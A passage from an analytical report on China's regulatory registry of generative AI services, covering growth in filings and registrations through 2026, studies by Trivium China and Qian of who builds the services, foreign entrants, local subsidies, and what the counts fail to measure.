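- MathGPT comes from the education company TAL and teaches mathematics.
- Kunlun, PetroChina's 70-billion-parameter model, supports geological research and office work. According to state media, China Mobile, Huawei and iFlytek helped to develop it.
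- Qianrang, from a company under the civil aviation authority, answers passengers' questions about fares and routes and helps airports to predict crowding.
- Xiyan, from a private company in Ningxia, tells residents about their social security and housing funds.

Each filed service is one entry on the list, so a national laboratory's large model counts the same as a regional help desk.

### Growth since 2024

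36Kr's figures for May 2024, a month after the CAC put its first list online, imply roughly 137 filed services. In early August, Wang Jingtao, a vice minister at the CAC, gave a figure of more than 180, according to TechNode's *China now has over 180 LLMs approved for general use* (2024). The CAC's later totals are as follows, with the number of registered applications for each filed service in the last column:

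| Date | Filed services | Registered applications | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 188 | – | – |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 | 0.35 |
| 31 March 2025 | 346 | – | – |
| 30 June 2025 | 439 | 233 | 0.53 |
| 1 November 2025 | 611 | 306 | 0.50 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | 0.58 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 | 0.61 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | 0.66 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | 0.77 |

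The mid-2025 figures come from MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025), and the year-end figures from its *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The June 2026 totals come from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

New filings rose from about 37 services a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Registrations grew faster. In 2025, 330 applications completed registration, compared with 446 newly filed services. In the first ten months of 2026, registrations exceeded filings, 520 to 497.

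The rising ratio suggests that more companies are building products on models that others have already filed. The timing supports this. Qian, whose data run to November 2025, found that registrations surged about three months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and filings about six months after. Registration usually takes less time, so companies that adopted DeepSeek's model unchanged would appear on the lists before those that developed their own. The ratio jumped to 0.53 by June, then slipped to 0.50 by November as filings caught up.

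But the ratio understates how much the industry reuses models, because fine-tuned versions of borrowed models count as filed services rather than registered ones. For example, the assistant that Mercedes-Benz filed in November 2025 uses Skylark, a model from Douyin, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025).

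The trend may also partly reflect the work of local offices. Jiangsu's office found 92 unlisted websites and apps in 2025, and any that then registered would have raised the count without being new products. The numbers also differ greatly between places. Beijing had 147 registered applications in January 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026), while Guangdong, which has a large technology industry, had only 47 in April.

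Two-month figures vary especially widely. Local offices registered 68 applications in May and June 2026 and 224 in September and October. Beijing announced 106 in a single batch that November, according to a headline carried with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). If those 106 belong to the September and October total, Beijing's batch made up nearly half of it.

### Trivium China's count of 3,739 tools

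In April 2025 Trivium China published the best-known attempt to describe the industry from the CAC's records. Its spreadsheet contains 3,739 generative tools, of which 3,234 came from the algorithm registry and only 505, or 13.5%, came from the two lists that the January notice counts. The 505 must include registered applications, because even by the end of June only 439 services had completed filing.

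Trivium China identified state-linked owners by running batches of company names through state databases. To sort the tools by field, it had DeepSeek's model choose one category for each and then checked a sample of 500. It warns that both steps produced some errors. The main findings were:

- Five places (Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Jiangsu) had nearly 80% of the tools.
- State-linked owners had about 834 tools, or 22%. The definition is broad and includes companies in which a state fund holds a small stake.
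- Foreign multinationals had 19 tools, or 0.5%.
- General-purpose and multimedia tools made up more than half. The largest specialised fields were education, with 222, and health, with 203. Agriculture had 11.

These shares mostly describe the older registry. The 834 state-linked tools could in principle include all 505 entries from the two lists, or none of them, so the 22% says little about who owns the filed services. Only for location is there a separate count of the CAC's list to compare:

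| Place | CAC list, November 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Combined records, April 2025 (Trivium China) |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 31% | 28% |
| Shanghai | 27% | 16% |
| Guangdong | 12% | 20% |
| Zhejiang | 8% | 10% |
| Jiangsu | 6% | 5% |
| All five | 84% | 80% |

The same five places lead in both columns, but Guangdong is well ahead of Shanghai in the combined records and well behind it on the CAC's list. This is true even if Shanghai's own lower count is correct. A ranking of provinces based on the 3,739 tools would therefore be wrong for filed services.

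Trivium China also expected competition to move from foundation models to applications, with fewer new general-purpose tools and many more specialised ones. The later totals support only part of this forecast, because registrations grew quickly but filings kept rising too. The totals don't show how many of the newer filings were for general-purpose models.

### Qian's study of developers

Qian examined more than 6,000 records and analyzed the two kinds of database separately. Qian used the filing and registration lists to show who was developing and deploying models, and the deep synthesis entries to show what the leading developers were building. This separation makes the study a better guide to who owns the filed services. However, the study isn't fully independent evidence, because part of its data came from Trivium China's spreadsheet.

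Private companies dominated both development and deployment in every year from 2023. State bodies became more active but remained secondary. The most active state bodies included China Telecom, with five models, China Mobile, with three, and the IT group Inspur, with seven. Trivium China's combined count lists 38 tools for China Telecom, 41 for China Mobile and 28 for Inspur. Most of that difference probably comes from the registry, where a company can have separate entries for a ringtone generator, a voice recognition system and a customer service bot.

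Most of the state-linked models that Qian describes are specialised. Tongji University's civil engineering college built CivilGPT for its own discipline, and a government information centre in Guangxi built a model for legal cooperation with South-East Asia. Qian also found five medical assistants deployed by public hospitals and seven customer service assistants deployed by state-controlled banks. Only three entries resembled AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

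Trivium China sees a larger role for state laboratories at the frontier. It found at least 30 tools connected with the Chinese Academy of Sciences and considers some state-backed research cutting-edge. Qian also notes that a few institutions, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, build general-purpose models. The two accounts are compatible if a small number of laboratories do advanced work while most state bodies make narrow tools. Neither Trivium nor Qian tested the models, so their judgements about quality rely on evidence from outside the records.

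Qian uses these findings to argue against the idea of a centrally directed national race to build the most advanced AI. The records show many private companies pursuing different products, from virtual livestream hosts to shopping assistants. But they contain nothing about state contracts, bank loans or informal instructions to private companies, so a private owner's name on an entry is weak evidence of how much the government influences the work.

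### Foreign companies

All 19 foreign tools in Trivium China's study have algorithm registry numbers. They belong to 13 multinationals and include IKEA's shopping assistant and a GE Healthcare tool that answers questions about equipment manuals. Trivium China therefore found no clear case of a foreign company on either of the two newer lists in April 2025, although it was unsure about Grammarly.

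The first foreign companies completed filing that autumn. 崔 and colleagues name three products: the Mercedes-Benz assistant in Beijing, and Tesla's xBot customer service and Volvo's in-house assistant, Xiaowo, in Shanghai. Apple and Samsung followed with their on-device services in July 2026. Samsung already had two entries in the algorithm registry by April 2025.

These five companies sell cars or electronics, with AI as an added feature. Trivium China had seen the same pattern in the registry, where only the design company Canva offered a tool for other businesses to build on. Foreign companies were using AI to stay competitive in their existing markets, not to compete with Chinese developers in supplying models.

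The lists show less about which foreign products people in China use. In a June 2024 survey that Wang and colleagues report, Baidu's Ernie Bot ranked first, used by 11.5% of Chinese internet users, followed by ChatGPT at 7.0% and Google's Gemini at 3.8%. Foreign companies had not yet completed filing then, so ChatGPT and Gemini were absent from the CAC's list.

### Local subsidies

Many local governments pay companies to complete filing, which gives companies a reason to file that has little to do with the quality of their models. Qian reports one-time rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) per filing. The upper figure needs correcting for Xuhui, the Shanghai district that Qian cites. There, according to 崔 and colleagues, 5 million yuan is the most that one company can receive in total, for filings and registrations together. Their survey of local policies shows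 that direct rewards are usually much smaller:

| Place | Reward for filing | Limit per company |
|---|---|---|
| Hongshan, Wuhan | 1 million yuan per model | 2 million yuan a year |
| Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area | 1 million yuan | One payment |
| Longhua, Shenzhen | 500,000 yuan per model | 2 million yuan a year |
| Hangzhou | Up to 500,000 yuan, depending on testing costs | One payment |
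| Zhuhai | Up to 250,000 yuan per model | 500,000 yuan in total |
| Xuanwu, Nanjing | 200,000 yuan | One payment |

Some places offer larger sums to companies with filed models but tie the money to spending. Shijingshan in Beijing covers up to 30% of computing costs, capped at 10 million yuan. A company that has done hardly any training would get little from such a subsidy.

Even 1 million yuan could matter to a small developer. According to Qian, the start-up MiniMax reported spending $535,000 on rented computing for its M1 model, about four times that amount. Where the reward is per model, a company can earn more by filing two narrow models than one broad one. Qian suspects that some entries reflect companies moving to places with better incentives, but doesn't estimate how many.

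Subsidies probably don't explain why filings are so concentrated. The five leading places already had 84% of the entries in November 2024, before most of the policies in the survey took effect. They also had the most technology companies, skilled workers and investment. Qian's figure for late 2025 is similar, at over 80%.

However, most of the payment schemes reward filing and not registration, so a company that could use an existing model unchanged has some reason to fine-tune it and file instead. If many companies did this, the ratio of registrations to filings would understate the use of existing models even more.

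### What a count measures

The number of entries is a poor guide to a company's technical strength. In Trivium China's data, Alibaba and its affiliate Ant had 66 tools and the games company NetEase had 37, while DeepSeek had three. Large groups have many entries because they have many subsidiaries and apps. A developer that keeps improving one model may need only one entry, since new versions rarely appear on the lists.

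The entries also aren't all separate technical achievements. Trivium China found 971 tools with "large model" in their names and made an informed guess that most were lightly fine-tuned copies of models such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. The public records don't identify the underlying model, but officials collect some of this information on the filing form, so the CAC could publish a better figure.

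The totals are also a poor guide to how many services are still running. Trivium China describes its 3,739 tools as "operating in China", but the CAC's figures are cumulative. Its total of 748 is exactly the 302 services at the end of 2024 plus the 446 added in 2025, and its total of 1,245 is the 1,112 at the end of August 2026 plus the 133 added by October. If any services closed in those periods, the CAC did not subtract them.

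Qian notes that the records exclude companies' internal tools, military research and services that operate only overseas. An AI system that runs a factory or helps design weapons could matter more to China's economy or security than hundreds of consumer chatbots.

User numbers don't fill these gaps. In August 2024, Wang Jingtao said the approved services had 564 million registered users, according to TechNode. But the June 2024 survey reported by Wang and colleagues found that 230 million people in China had ever used a generative AI product. The larger figure presumably includes people more than once if they joined several services. By January 2026, the Beijing Municipal Government reported 1.439 billion registered users for the city's leading models alone, more than China's population.
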